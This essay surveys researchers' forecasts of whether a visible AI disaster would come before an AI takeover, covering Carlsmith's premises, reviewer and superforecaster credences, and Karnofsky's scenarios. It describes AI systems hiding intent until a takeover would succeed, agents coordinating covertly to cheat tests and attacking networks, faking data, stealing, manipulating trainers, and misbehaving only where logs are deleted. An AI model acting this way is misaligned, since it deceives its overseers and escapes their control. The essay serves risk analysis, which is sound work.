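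Christiano asked whether the claim was true of humans. Kokotajlo thought it was. He argued that almost nobody could get close to taking over the world, and that only a tiny fraction of people have a decent chance and are motivated and reckless enough to try. If those people had been more capable, their chances would have been better than decent. But he conceded that if ordinary evil deeds count as a warning, the claim is false of humans and would be false of AI.

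Kokotajlo returned to the subject in the argument over Hubinger's post, where he asked Shah for graded probabilities. Shah had objected that Hubinger's story required AI systems as a group to go abruptly from barely being able to deceive anyone to being able to carry out a coordinated takeover. Kokotajlo disagreed, arguing that skill at taking over the world, skill at deception, and skill at judging whether a takeover would currently work could all improve gradually. If AI systems became good at deceiving and at judging their chances before they became good at taking over, they would know not to try until they were likely to succeed, so the first attempt would succeed.

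His analogy was a ship's captain who suspects the crew might mutiny. Mutinous sailors are smart enough to keep quiet until morale is low, the captain is unpopular and enough of them know the others feel the same way. The crew's ability and disloyalty change gradually, but the captain probably sees no failed mutiny before the real one.

The analogy shows that gradual progress doesn't guarantee a failed attempt. It is weaker as a forecast, because sailors can misjudge their strength or try to recruit someone loyal, and the captain might notice theft or desertion long before anyone tried to seize the ship. Copies of a single AI might avoid the recruiting problem, so the analogy works better if Hubinger is right about similarity.

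Shah similarly asked why an AI wouldn't deceive people about things other than taking over the world, for example by tricking a chief executive into handing over all of a company's money. Kokotajlo replied that the executive would try to recover the money or have the AI shut down, so the AI would gain little. He allowed for exceptions in which the AI could spend the money on lobbying for legal personhood, copy itself to North Korea, or have a short-term goal and not care what happened afterwards.

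Shah thought the same reasoning would imply, falsely, that no human ever deceives another until they can take over the world. Kokotajlo answered that humans are in a situation like a slow takeoff with many varied and widely distributed AI systems. He would also expect frauds like the one Shah described in such a future, but he thought other futures were more likely.

Shah agreed that the mutiny fairly illustrated the claim that there may be no failed AI takeover before a successful one, which is consistent with the 20% chance he gave of a failed attempt. He didn't think the claim was particularly relevant to predicting the future, and he rejected Hubinger's broader claim that, without a discontinuity, there might plausibly be no warning shot for deception. Kokotajlo agreed that there would probably be various "weak" warning shots. By the end, he and Shah disagreed less about what would happen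 than about how people would respond. Kokotajlo expected weak warnings to make institutions moderately more cautious and a failed takeover to make them much more cautious. Shah expected even weak warnings to cause a major increase in caution, unless people were already being very careful.

Another comment in the discussion, probably also Kokotajlo's, defined a warning shot as an event that causes at least a death or the loss of millions of dollars. Its writer thought there would be plenty of evidence of danger anyway, and that a warning shot had to persuade people whom the evidence had not persuaded. Shah mainly cared whether an event could create agreement among experts, which a discovery during training could do. The writer then moved towards Shah's definition, and so towards a higher probability of a warning shot, mostly in deference to Shah, who had more regular contact with AI experts.

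The only number Kokotajlo gave in his own argument was the 5% for an AI that attempts a risky takeover and fails. He has since written full-length scenarios of AI development, which are a better guide to his later views than these comments.

### Bensinger's 12%

Rob Bensinger of MIRI wrote on social media that a warning shot was "a realistic possibility", but he guessed that it "won't happen before AI destroys the world". He added that it might also come too late to make any difference, six weeks before the end rather than six years.

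In 2022, when someone on the EA Forum asked what he meant by a warning shot, he described an event in which people widely perceive AI to have caused a very large amount of destruction. It would be about as sudden as the 9/11 attacks and at least a tenth as shocking, tragic and deadly. Those attacks killed nearly 3,000 people, so his threshold is roughly 300 deaths. The definition doesn't specify how AI causes the destruction, so it includes accidents with narrow AI systems that have no goals of their own.

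He gave a 12% chance that such an event would happen at some point, a 6% chance of one more than six years before AI destroys or saves the world, and a 10% chance of one in the last six years. These figures are consistent only if about 4% of futures contain both an early disaster and a late one. Half of his 12% involves a disaster more than six years before that outcome, which makes the figures less bleak than the remark about six weeks.

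The questioner had asked for the chance of a warning shot after which the world survives for at least three years. Bensinger's figures imply a chance between 6% and 12%. He called his numbers unstable, had very low confidence in them, and expected other people at MIRI to give totally different ones. He also said he wouldn't want to depend on a plan that assumed either that there would be warning shots or that there would be none.

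Bensinger thought humanity's chance of survival was very low, and used 1% in one of his examples. At 1%, almost every future ends in catastrophe, and his estimate implies that 11% to 12% of catastrophes follow a visible disaster, whether or not the futures in which humanity survives include one. Lifland's 75% is also close to a share of catastrophes, so the two figures are nearly comparable, but they differ by a factor of six. Part of the gap arises because Bensinger required hundreds of deaths and Lifland set no minimum severity. The rest would be a real disagreement, but neither gave enough detail to measure it.

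Bensinger expected warnings to come late, probably in part because he thought there would be little time. By default, he expected the first developer of AI with human-level general ability to have between three months and five years before someone else destroyed the world with a similar system. A disaster caused by AI at that level would have to happen within that interval.

He separately estimated the effect of a warning. He imagined a future in which human-level AI arrives in 2050 with a 1% chance of going well, and then added a warning shot in 2023. He gave an 85% chance that the warning shot would have no major effect, 12% that it would make the situation a lot worse and 3% that it would make it a lot better. This 12% is a separate estimate from his 12% chance of a disaster.

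Bensinger argued that a good outcome requires people to get many things right, and a shock might at best correct one of them, the level of fear. Regulation might slow the most safety-conscious developers more than the reckless ones, or turn machine-learning researchers against safety work. A frightening demonstration could also convince people that AI is powerful and worth much more investment. He was more excited by the idea of an excellent podcast on alignment becoming popular among researchers.

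### Soares and Yudkowsky

In October 2022, Nate Soares, who then led MIRI, also separated the chance of a warning from the response to it. *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (Soares, 2022) considers only the response and gives no probability that a warning will come. His example was gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. Governments had still not banned it after COVID-19 cost trillions of dollars and killed tens of millions of people. He thought a ban would be far easier to agree on than restrictions on AI, because so few people profit from the research.

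Several commenters objected to Soares that COVID was only one example. Governments had acted after 9/11, and had prepared for the Y2K bug before it could do damage. Another commenter thought a warning might persuade the leading AI companies to slow down even if policy never changed. These objections can raise estimates of how useful a warning would be without changing estimates of how likely one is.

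In *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Soares and Yudkowsky began their answer with "Maybe". They didn't think it was an easy call whether major events would raise more alarm about AI. They were much more confident that "Superintelligences don't give warning shots." They argued that an AI able to kill everyone would not make the kind of clumsy mistake that lets people stop it at the last moment, so a disaster that could serve as a warning would almost have to come from a much less capable AI.

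They also argued that the danger may not grow in proportion to ability. An AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence doesn't destroy a tenth of the planet, just as primates a tenth of the way to becoming hominids didn't travel a tenth of the distance to the moon. AI systems might therefore show no unmistakably alarming behaviour while they are still too weak to be dangerous. This argument doesn't depend on any AI being deceptive or patient, so it would still stand if Hubinger were wrong about AI systems waiting. It does depend on ability turning into danger quite suddenly, whereas the harm in Christiano's examples, AI systems that embezzle or desert, would not need a superintelligence.

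Soares and Yudkowsky also considered whether a disaster would help. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon that killed a large part of the population, AI companies might say that the real risk had always been AI in the wrong hands and that they needed to build better defences quickly. If the terrorist had first tricked the AI into cooperating, the companies might conclude that the AI should have been more intelligent. Soares and Yudkowsky allowed that this might be too cynical. They noted that after 9/11 the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to. Politicians who were ready could similarly use a minor AI disaster to ban superintelligence.

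They thought there had already been warning signs, including AI systems that attempted blackmail or escape in laboratory tests, and that people had mostly dismissed them. The writer Gwern made a related point after Microsoft's Bing chatbot behaved strangely in 2023. A reply to *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, another EA Forum post, relays his argument that a "warning shot" is a conclusion, not an observation. On that view, a visible disaster could warn nobody, because people who did not already worry about AI would explain it some other way. A forecaster could then put the chance of a disaster near 100% and the chance of a warning near zero.

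### Which disasters these claims exclude

The claims differ most in how much they leave open.

| Author and date | Failed attempt at takeover | Lesser harm by a deceptive AI | Disaster from misuse, accident or a much weaker AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, 2020 | Very unlikely | Unlikely by default | Outside his claim |
| Kokotajlo, 2020 | About 5% for a failed gamble | Weak warnings probable | Outside his claim |
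| Bensinger, 2022 | Included in his 12% if deadly enough | Included in his 12% if deadly enough | Included in his 12% if deadly enough |
| Soares and Yudkowsky, 2025 | Excluded for a superintelligence | Possible, no number | Possible, no number |

None of these researchers rules out every disaster. Bensinger comes closest, because his 12% covers any cause, but his threshold excludes a cyberattack that costs billions and kills nobody. Hubinger makes the broadest claim about deceptive AI, but it doesn't cover a terrorist using an obedient one. Someone could accept all the reasoning about patient AI systems and still agree with Shah's 90% for crimes such as embezzlement, provided other AI systems commit them.

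### The summer of 2026

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did not wait to act. CBS News (2026) reports in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* that about 1,200 agents that were not supposed to be in contact shared a covert message board, and that 700 of them took part in the attack. In a separate incident, agents gave themselves greater privileges in software that OpenAI hosted and attacked the company's internal networks.

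The agents coordinated on a large scale, as Hubinger had expected similar systems to do, and some pressed others to sacrifice themselves for what they called the "collective". But they coordinated to cheat on tests, and people found out. This is evidence against the idea that any AI capable of organising in secret will also be patient enough to stay hidden. It is weaker evidence about the systems Hubinger had in mind, which have long-term aims to protect, because agents trying to pass a test had little to gain by waiting.

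Two months later, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) marked the book's anniversary with a review of the year. It describes agents that broke loose inside OpenAI in May, two months before the Hugging Face attack, and how swarms acquired resources and internet access. It also notes that OpenAI's first announcements understated how bad the incidents were. These events fit the "Maybe" of 2025 reasonably well, since the agents were far from superintelligent and made mistakes that people could discover, but they don't test the claim that a superintelligence would give no warning.

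## Carlsmith's argument and the probability it implies

Joe Carlsmith never published a probability that a visible disaster would come before a catastrophe, but in 2021 he divided the path to an AI catastrophe into six steps and gave a probability for each. One step is a failure that causes more than $1 trillion of damage, and the next is that failure growing into a takeover. His numbers therefore imply a probability of a disaster of that size that does not lead to a takeover, though this figure is easy to misread.

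### The six premises

Carlsmith wrote about AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand the world well enough to see how power over people would help those plans succeed. He calls them APS systems, for "advanced", "planning" and "strategically aware". Power helps with almost any objective, so an APS system whose objectives differ from what its developers intended has a reason to seek power.

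Carlsmith's six premises all concern what happens by 2070. He gave each one a credence, meaning a subjective probability, assuming that all the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Credence | Product so far (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways once released than to build ones that will, but that still look attractive to release | 40% | 20.8% |
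| 4. Some released systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gave premise 3 only 40% because a developer only needs a system that behaves well in the situations it will actually meet, not in every conceivable one. He thought strongly penalising visible power-seeking during training might help a lot. He also expected testing to reveal many problems, unless a system deceived its testers, and he wasn't sure how common such deception would be.

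Carlsmith gave premise 4 a 35% chance of being false, partly because he expected "a good number" of warning shots before any failure on this scale. The premise can then be true only if people respond to them badly. The systems' goals might also be too short-term, or their abilities too limited, for them to do so much damage, and companies and governments have strong reasons to avoid mistakes that expensive. He still thought the premise more likely true than false, because he expected some developers to be reckless and was pessimistic about international coordination.

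In a brief explanation of premise 5, Carlsmith wrote that there is "a very big difference" between $1 trillion of damage, which he equated to about six Hurricane Katrinas, and the disempowerment of everyone. But he thought a world that had allowed that much damage would be in serious trouble, and he was far from certain that it would recover.

Carlsmith rounded the total to 5% and said he would probably add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that do not fit all the premises. He called the numbers unstable. When he tried low and high values for each premise, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

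By March 2022, when he gave the talk published as *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, he had raised his estimate to above 10% and become more worried about premises 2 to 5 in particular. A note he added to the report that May also puts it above 10%. He said in the talk that he hadn't pinned down his current estimates, so the only full set of credences dates from April 2021.

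### What the credences imply

If premises 1 to 3 are true, Carlsmith's numbers imply a 35% chance that power-seeking AI does less than $1 trillion of damage, a 39% chance (0.65 × 0.60) that it does more than that without permanently disempowering humanity, and a 26% chance (0.65 × 0.40) that it does more than that and permanently disempowers humanity.

Premises 1 to 3 have a combined probability of 20.8%, so the overall chance of a trillion-dollar failure without disempowerment is about 8% (0.208 × 0.39), and the chance of one with disempowerment is about 5%.

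These overall figures would change if Carlsmith's later credences replaced the old ones, though perhaps not by much. With invented credences of 90% for premise 2, 50% for premise 3, 75% for premise 4 and 50% for premise 5, the total chance of catastrophe would be about 10%, roughly in line with his revision. The chance of a trillion-dollar failure without disempowerment would be 11% overall and 37.5% given premises 1 to 3, close to the original 39%. The chance of such a failure rises with the credence in premise 4 and falls with the credence in premise 5.

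The implied figure can be calculated only because Carlsmith separated these two steps. In an appendix, he restates the argument with three premises and assigns a 20% chance to the last, that misaligned systems disempower humanity. The total is still about 5%, but a large disaster short of disempowerment no longer appears as a separate outcome.

### Why 60 to 40 is not the chance of a disaster first

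Premise 5 gives a 40% chance that, once the damage exceeds $1 trillion, disempowerment follows by 2070, and so a 60% chance that it does not. These figures cover only the outcome by that date, not the order of events, so they don't forecast whether a disaster would come before a catastrophe.

Some futures that end in disempowerment might include an earlier disaster that people contained. For example, AI systems might crash a financial network in 2045 and cause $2 trillion in losses. People might then shut those systems down and carry on, but lose control to better systems in 2060. Under Carlsmith's premises, that future would count only as a disempowerment, even though a visible disaster came first.

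In other futures, the first trillion dollars of damage might come in the opening week of the takeover. Premise 4 would then be true without any separate event that could have warned people.

Carlsmith's credences imply that AI causes more than a trillion dollars of damage in about 135 of 1,000 possible futures. Humanity is disempowered by 2070 in 54 of those 135 and avoids it in the other 81. The credences don't determine how many of the 54 had an earlier, contained disaster of the same size.

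| Disempowerment futures with an earlier contained disaster (assumed) | All futures with a survivable disaster | Takeovers that had such a disaster first | Chance of takeover after such a disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of 54 | 81 in 1,000 (8%) | 0% | 0% |
| 27 of 54 | 108 in 1,000 (11%) | 50% | 25% |
| All 54 | 135 in 1,000 (13.5%) | 100% | 40% |

All the figures in the table are calculated from the 2021 credences. They put the probability of a survivable disaster of this kind between about 8% and 13.5%, and they imply that takeover follows such a disaster at most 40% of the time. They do not limit the share of takeovers that come after a disaster, which is the closest measure of whether we would get a warning. Lifland's 75% and Bensinger's 11% to 12% are both roughly estimates of that share, and either is compatible with Carlsmith's premises.

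The range from 8% to 13.5% covers only damage by power-seeking APS systems in futures where premises 1 to 3 hold. A terrorist using an obedient AI could do as much harm, and so could a weaker system that makes a mistake. Adding those events would raise the total, so 8% is a minimum for AI disasters of this size from all causes, and the total could exceed 13.5%.

Premise 4 also sets a damage threshold of $1 trillion, which another Chernobyl would not reach. Carlsmith lists the cost of Chernobyl as about $770 billion and that of Hurricane Katrina as about $160 billion. The threshold applies to combined damage, so a thousand thefts of $1 billion each would meet it, and people might never think of them as one disaster. The 8% is therefore a minimum for the probability of the harm, but not for the probability of a disaster that the public recognises.

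Some of the 81 futures might also turn out badly. Carlsmith considers cases in which an AI has hidden so many copies of itself that people could remove them only by something as extreme as shutting down the internet, so they might decide to share power with it. Premise 5 would be false because humanity would not be fully disempowered, but he thought this would already be "quite dire" and might not last. A future in which a takeover is completed in 2075 would also count among the 81, because the premises only cover the period up to 2070.

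### Why he would not rely on warning shots

Carlsmith expected warning shots because weaker systems are worse at predicting when people will catch them, so they are more likely to misbehave where people can stop them. He thought researchers might plausibly put much of their effort into provoking such behaviour in contained tests.

Carlsmith has a higher standard for the most worrying type of warning, in which a system behaves well during testing while planning to seek power after release. To do this, the system must understand itself, its testers and the difference between a test and the real world. He did not think that GPT-3 giving false information qualified, whereas Shah had included GPT-3's nonsense answers at the bottom of his list of warnings.

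Carlsmith also thought it plausible that AI failures would gradually get worse after release, with systems stealing money, seizing infrastructure or manipulating people on a large scale, and that people would contain them each time. Each serious incident could lead to recalls, new laws or international agreements. A frightening enough incident might lead to a global ban on certain automated systems, a step nobody would consider today. He pointed out that countries had cut back on nuclear power after high-profile accidents, and that humanity had mostly avoided human cloning for ethical reasons.

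Carlsmith thought that people who expect warning shots to be enough if AI improves gradually are too optimistic, because people can recognise a problem without being able to solve it. A fix can remove the evidence of a problem and leave its cause in place, as in his example of training that punishes only detectable lies.

Carlsmith also expected warning shots to become rarer as systems improved, whether or not they became safer. A more capable system can better predict what its developers want to see and which attempts at misbehaviour would fail. A run of good behaviour could therefore mean that researchers have solved the problem, or that systems have learned to misbehave only when they are likely to succeed.

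In a footnote, Carlsmith adds that knowing that power is useful may require much the same understanding as knowing how to avoid getting caught. If so, the period in which AI systems openly seek power "could be quite short, or even non-existent", even if AI in general improves gradually. This resembles Kokotajlo's argument that a system would learn to judge its chances before it could win, but Carlsmith presents it as a possibility and gives no probability.

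Some people may still carry on because they think the risk is lower than others do, or because they accept it for profit or military advantage. This puts pressure on more cautious competitors. Carlsmith compares this to climate change, which was still getting worse when he wrote, although scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, senior politicians began to pay attention in the late 1960s and a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s. He acknowledges that harm from AI might be more immediate and easier to trace to its source, which would make people quicker to act.

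In the 2022 talk, Carlsmith said that an AI breaking out of a laboratory and stealing cryptocurrency would be "interesting", and that people would pay close attention if an AI killed somebody. He was much less sure that this attention would prevent a repeat, and noted that people working on pandemic prevention had found governments' response to COVID-19 disappointing. His best guess was that people would be quite aware of the danger before a catastrophe and keep going anyway.

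On this view, if a warning shot leads people to fix the problem, premise 4 is false and the outcome falls within the 35% with less than $1 trillion of damage. The 39% covers large failures that happened despite any earlier warnings. Someone who expected warnings to be both common and effective could therefore have a very low implied figure.

A survivable disaster could also make a later takeover more likely. A system that has behaved well since its release may be waiting because open power-seeking is too risky. Carlsmith suggests that the system might decide differently if other misaligned systems had disrupted civilisation so badly that people were less able to stop it.

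### What the reviewers' credences imply

Open Philanthropy asked a range of people to review a draft of the report. Carlsmith published twelve of the reviews, with the reviewers' probabilities, in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021). He added Lifland's review in 2022 and one by the philosopher Ben Levinstein in 2023. The other reviewers included the philosophers Christian Tarsney, David Thorstad and David Wallace, as well as Kokotajlo and Soares. Most reviewers answered the same six questions, so the same calculation can be done with their answers.

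In the table, a survivable failure is one that causes more than $1 trillion of damage without permanent disempowerment by 2070. The figures in the last three columns are calculated, and none of the reviewers stated them.

| Reviewer | Premise 4 | Premise 5 | Survivable failure, given premises 1–3 (arithmetic) | Survivable failure, overall (arithmetic) | Disempowerment, overall (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
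| Anonymous computer scientist | Over 80% | Far below 1% | Over 79% | No figure for premise 3 | No figure for premise 3 |
| Aschenbrenner | 65% | 20% | 52% | 4.2% | 1.0% |
| Levinstein | 80% | 50% | 40% | 12.7% | 12.7% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 40% | 39% | 8.1% | 5.4% |
| Garfinkel | 50% | 30% | 35% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Thorstad | 30% | 0.5% | 30% | 0.004% | 0.00002% |
| Wallace | 95% | 75% | 24% | 0.6% | 1.7% |
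| Nanda | 63% | 64% | 23% | 5.2% | 9.2% |
| Tarsney | 40% | 50% | 20% | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| Lifland | 90% | 80% | 18% | 7.9% | 31.6% |
| Kokotajlo | 90% | 95% | 4.5% | 2.3% | 44.4% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 10% | 90% | 1% | 0.4% | 3.2% |

Soares is missing because he combined the later premises into one. He gave a 95% chance of existential catastrophe once dangerous systems were possible and hard to align, and more than 77% overall. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* he agreed that the risk was at least 5% but thought 5% was much too low. He thought only AI systems within a narrow range of ability would cause failures that were both large and correctable, and that people would respond badly to any warning.

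Kokotajlo's implied figure of 2.3% and Garfinkel's of 1.3% are both low, but they come from opposite beliefs. Garfinkel thought dangerous systems fairly unlikely by 2070, while Kokotajlo thought they were likely and that almost no large failure would be survivable. Kokotajlo objected that much of the optimism about AI depends on warning shots, and that there are many ways not to get suitable ones. He put the total risk at 65%, higher than the 44% his premises imply, because he distrusted arguments that multiply many steps together.

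The anonymous software engineer has the lowest figure given premises 1 to 3, 1%, but was optimistic about warning shots. This reviewer put premise 4 at only 10% because they expected early failures, and the response to them, to prevent most trillion-dollar disasters. They put premise 5 at 90%, meaning that if such a disaster happened anyway, it would probably end in disempowerment. The 1% is therefore not their estimate of the chance of a warning, which they thought was high.

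Lifland's 18% is similarly a poor guide to how likely he thought warnings were. A 2022 comment, probably his, gives a 75% chance of at least one warning shot, but it sets no minimum size and assumes a future heading for doom. His review counts only trillion-dollar failures that people survive until 2070, so the two estimates don't contradict each other.

### The superforecasters' answers

Open Philanthropy also recommended a $231,000 contract with Good Judgment, a forecasting company, to have the report reviewed by superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions. Twenty-one of them answered questions about it independently in September 2022. Good Judgment then posted the questions on a platform where the forecasters could challenge each other and other superforecasters could join in. It reopened the questions for final updates in May 2023.

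| Superforecasters' medians | Premise 4 | Premise 5 | Survivable failure, given premises 1–3 (arithmetic) | Survivable failure, overall (arithmetic) | Disempowerment, overall (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | 30% | 13.5% | 26% | 7.4% | 1.2% |
| May 2023 | 25% | 5% | 24% | 9.9% | 0.5% |

The final medians for premises 1 to 3 were 80%, 90% and 58%, all higher than Carlsmith's. The superforecasters thought it more likely than he did that developers would build dangerous systems, but they were much more confident that people would keep control of them. Multiplying the medians gives a probability of about 10% for a survivable trillion-dollar failure, close to Carlsmith's 8%. The superforecasters' 0.5% for disempowerment is about a tenth of his 5.4%.

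In *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Carlsmith (2023) uses the superforecasters' median estimates to calculate about a 10% chance of at least $1 trillion of damage by 2070, about 0.5% for full disempowerment and about 0.2% for existential catastrophe. But the superforecasters' direct estimate of all six premises being true was 1%, five times the product of their medians. A product of medians need not match what any single forecaster believes.

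Doing the calculation separately for each person who answered in September 2022 gives a median of 15% for a survivable failure given premises 1 to 3, compared with 26% in the table. The overall median is about 2.5%, compared with 7.4% in the table, and individual figures range from almost zero to about 65%. The apparent agreement with Carlsmith is therefore weak evidence that a typical superforecaster shared his view of large disasters. Good Judgment's final medians came from a larger group that had discussed the questions, and might have fewer of these problems.

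Of the original 21 superforecasters, 19 gave premise 5 less than 50%, so they thought that even if misaligned systems caused more than $1 trillion of damage, the systems would probably not disempower humanity by 2070. The group's answers to premise 4 varied much more, with a median of 13.5% among the ten whom Good Judgment classed as AI experts and 40% among the other eleven.

The 2070 deadline may exclude some later takeovers. Good Judgment asked a separate question about loss of control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human-level general ability. Assuming AGI exists by 2070, the superforecasters gave a 6% chance that losing control of it would cause human extinction or drastically curtail humanity's future by 2200. They gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070, so the implied chance of catastrophe by this route alone is about 2.4%, more than twice the 1% they gave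 for catastrophe by 2070. The two questions define dangerous AI differently, but the gap suggests that some disasters counted as survivable by 2070 could still come before a later catastrophe.

Carlsmith lowered his estimate only somewhat in response to the superforecasters. Their written arguments had not changed his view much, and he was unsure how far to trust their forecasts on questions decades away, where they have less of a track record. He also said he had already taken into account that many thoughtful people were less worried than he was. He did not publish new probabilities for premises 4 and 5.

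### His later writing on learning from failures

Carlsmith (2024), in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, returns to the question of what people can learn before the first critical try. He ties that moment to AI systems having a "decisive strategic advantage", which he defines roughly as the ability to kill or disempower all humans if they try.

Like Christiano in 2022, Carlsmith argues that people can still learn from failures before that point, including by catching AI systems that attempt to take over. His example of getting something right the first time is the moon landing, which engineers could practise for in less dangerous conditions that were similar enough to the real thing. He thinks much of the worry about AI is that no such practice is possible, which he treats as a separate claim that needs its own argument.

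That gives a different way to judge a visible disaster, by how closely the systems and their circumstances resemble those of a possible takeover. A failed takeover attempt by systems that badly misjudged their strength could give clear evidence of their goals. It might reveal much less about systems that know they would win, because they face a choice that the earlier systems never had.

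## Karnofsky and the authors of written scenarios

Carlsmith broke the path to catastrophe into steps and gave a probability for each. Other researchers have instead written stories with dates, fictional companies and newspaper headlines. Each story either includes a disaster before the catastrophe or doesn't, but its author need only think that this path is possible and worth describing. Some authors also think their path is more likely than any other single path.

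Even the most likely scenario can be very unlikely. If a scenario has ten steps, and its author gives each an 80% chance of following from the last, the whole scenario has about an 11% chance of happening.

The absence of a disaster is even harder to interpret. Suppose an author can imagine 20 different AI disasters before a takeover, each independent of the others and each with a 5% chance of happening. Each one is unlikely, so a story built from the most likely outcomes contains no disaster, yet the chance of at least one is 64%. The author could publish that story and, without contradiction, believe that a disaster would probably come first.

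The best-known story of this kind is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025). In November 2025 its authors added a similar clarification about dates "to prevent misunderstandings". They explained that when they published, 2027 was their modal (single most likely) year for artificial general intelligence. Their median estimates, the years by which they thought it as likely as not to exist, were somewhat later.

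A broad category of scenarios can have a much higher probability than any one scenario. The Windows on Theory blog post *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) sorts bad outcomes into families of scenarios. Thousands of different scenarios would fit one of these families, catastrophic misuse on a national or global scale. The families can overlap, though, so adding up their probabilities would count some futures more than once.

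### Karnofsky's default story

Holden Karnofsky co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, the funder for which Carlsmith wrote his report. Karnofsky (2023) described how things might go if people paid little attention to the risk of misaligned AI in *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, a post on his blog, Cold Takes. He called the story his "basic default picture" under that condition, but thought its details were very unlikely to match the future.

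Karnofsky used an approach he calls nearcasting, which assumes that transformative AI arrives in a world otherwise much like today's. He uses "transformative AI" to mean AI powerful enough to change the world, for instance by automating most scientific research. After an AI Chernobyl, the world would hardly resemble today's, so scenarios written this way tend to place any large disaster towards the end.

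The story begins with minor failures, in which AI customer service systems give false information, insult people or explain how to do something illegal. Companies create situations that provoke this behaviour and train the systems to avoid it. As far as anyone can tell, this works, and some people conclude that the market takes care of safety because nobody will buy a product that misbehaves.

Later, AI systems become about as useful to a research team as a top scientist, and companies give them open-ended tasks such as finding a profitable trading strategy. Some systems fake data to make their new algorithms look better than the old ones. Others break into bank accounts and steal money, or manipulate the people who train them into giving good feedback. Companies respond with more training and then catch fewer incidents.

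Karnofsky thought this training could teach the wrong lesson. In his story, an AI at first steals money whenever it can, then learns not to steal if people are likely to find out eventually. It starts to plan for thefts that nobody will ever discover, or for a time when it can join other AI systems in taking control, after which nobody could punish it. Christiano had also expected people to stamp out the obvious failures and leave only the patient systems, and Karnofsky's story describes how ordinary training might do this.

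Karnofsky illustrated the difficulty with an argument between two people at an AI company. One takes a chart showing a falling number of incidents as proof of safety. The other objects, much as Carlsmith did, that the systems may only be getting better at hiding misbehavior, but the company carries on.

The worst incidents come after companies have released AI systems throughout the economy. An AI steals a huge amount of money from a bank because the bank's own AI systems have disabled its security. Investigators suspect, and may prove, that the systems were communicating in code and planned to share the money. A new political party devoted to AI rights takes over a small country, and many people suspect that AI systems have bribed or manipulated its members. Some companies own vast numbers of AI servers and robot factories whose purpose nobody knows.

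Many people around the world then call for an immediate halt to AI development. Others dismiss the incidents as anomalies or argue that their own country has to stay ahead. Events also move too fast for anyone to react. By the time investigators understand one incident, developers have greatly improved the AI behind it. AI systems end up running companies and then countries, and people never regain control.

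Whether this story contains a visible disaster depends on how severe an event must be to count. The bank theft resembles the embezzlement in Shah's "moderate" grade. The seizure of a country would be far worse, but people only suspect that AI was behind it. Neither event has to kill anyone, so neither would necessarily meet Bensinger's requirement of several hundred deaths.

Karnofsky gave no probability for any of these incidents. He thought progress might accelerate so explosively that people would get fewer warnings than in the story, and he included the incidents for the sake of argument, to show that even intense warnings might not be enough. Treating them as his forecast would therefore overstate how much warning he expected. The story is much better evidence of how he thought people might respond. Like Carlsmith, he thought they could recognise the danger and keep going.

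Karnofsky did give numbers on other questions. He thought there was a more than 10% chance that AI able to automate scientific and technological progress would arrive within about 15 years. He noted that other people's estimates of the risk from misaligned AI ranged from about 1% to about 99%. He thought misalignment might turn out to be "pretty much a non-issue", in which case an authoritarian government might use AI to entrench itself, or people might use it to design weapons nobody can defend against. He did not say whether a smaller disaster would come before either of those.

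Karnofsky also wrote two stories in which people avoid catastrophe, one with a relatively gradual takeoff and the other with a more discontinuous takeoff. In *Success without dignity*, he wrote that there was a nontrivial chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the communities working on the problem hardly grew. He meant these two stories and the one that ends badly to explore different conditions, so the number of good and bad endings is not an estimate of their odds.

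### A disaster nobody can trace

Karnofsky recorded a podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, in July 2025. He had already joined the AI company Anthropic, and he has a large financial stake in it because his wife is its president and a co-founder. He said some people hope that an "AI Chernobyl" will persuade the world to act, and warned that one could happen without anyone knowing that AI was responsible.

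Many customers use AI models under zero-data-retention policies, so the company deletes every exchange. No employee sees the records, and a court couldn't obtain them. If something horrible happened, it might look as though the user had done it.

The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, could see how this would hide a person's misuse of AI, but asked whether it would also hide an AI that had gone rogue and tried to shut down an electricity grid. Karnofsky thought it would. The AI might use an employee's login details or hack into someone else's account. Without logs, investigators couldn't see what it had done or why, and might not be sure that an AI was involved. He also thought a clever AI could probably work out which customers had such a policy and misbehave only there. He compared the resulting uncertainty to that over the origin of COVID-19. He thought the virus had probably not escaped from a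 laboratory, but that people might have reacted differently if they had known for certain that it had.

The chance of a disaster and the chance of a visible disaster can therefore be quite different. If someone thinks there is a 60% chance of a single major AI disaster and expects investigators to miss AI's role a third of the time, the chance of a visible disaster is 40%. Most people who published estimates don't specify which they mean, though Shah's 60% is clearly for a visible disaster, because he required the event to be huge news.

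This gap depends partly on policy, because better records would make a disaster more likely to be noticed without making one more likely to happen. Karnofsky said that keeping records is technically easy and that the obstacles are privacy and business needs, which he considered legitimate. Companies could hold records securely for a limited time, or reward customers who agree to share them. He thought people who want strict regulation should pay more attention to record keeping, because they are relying on some dramatic event to create the political will.

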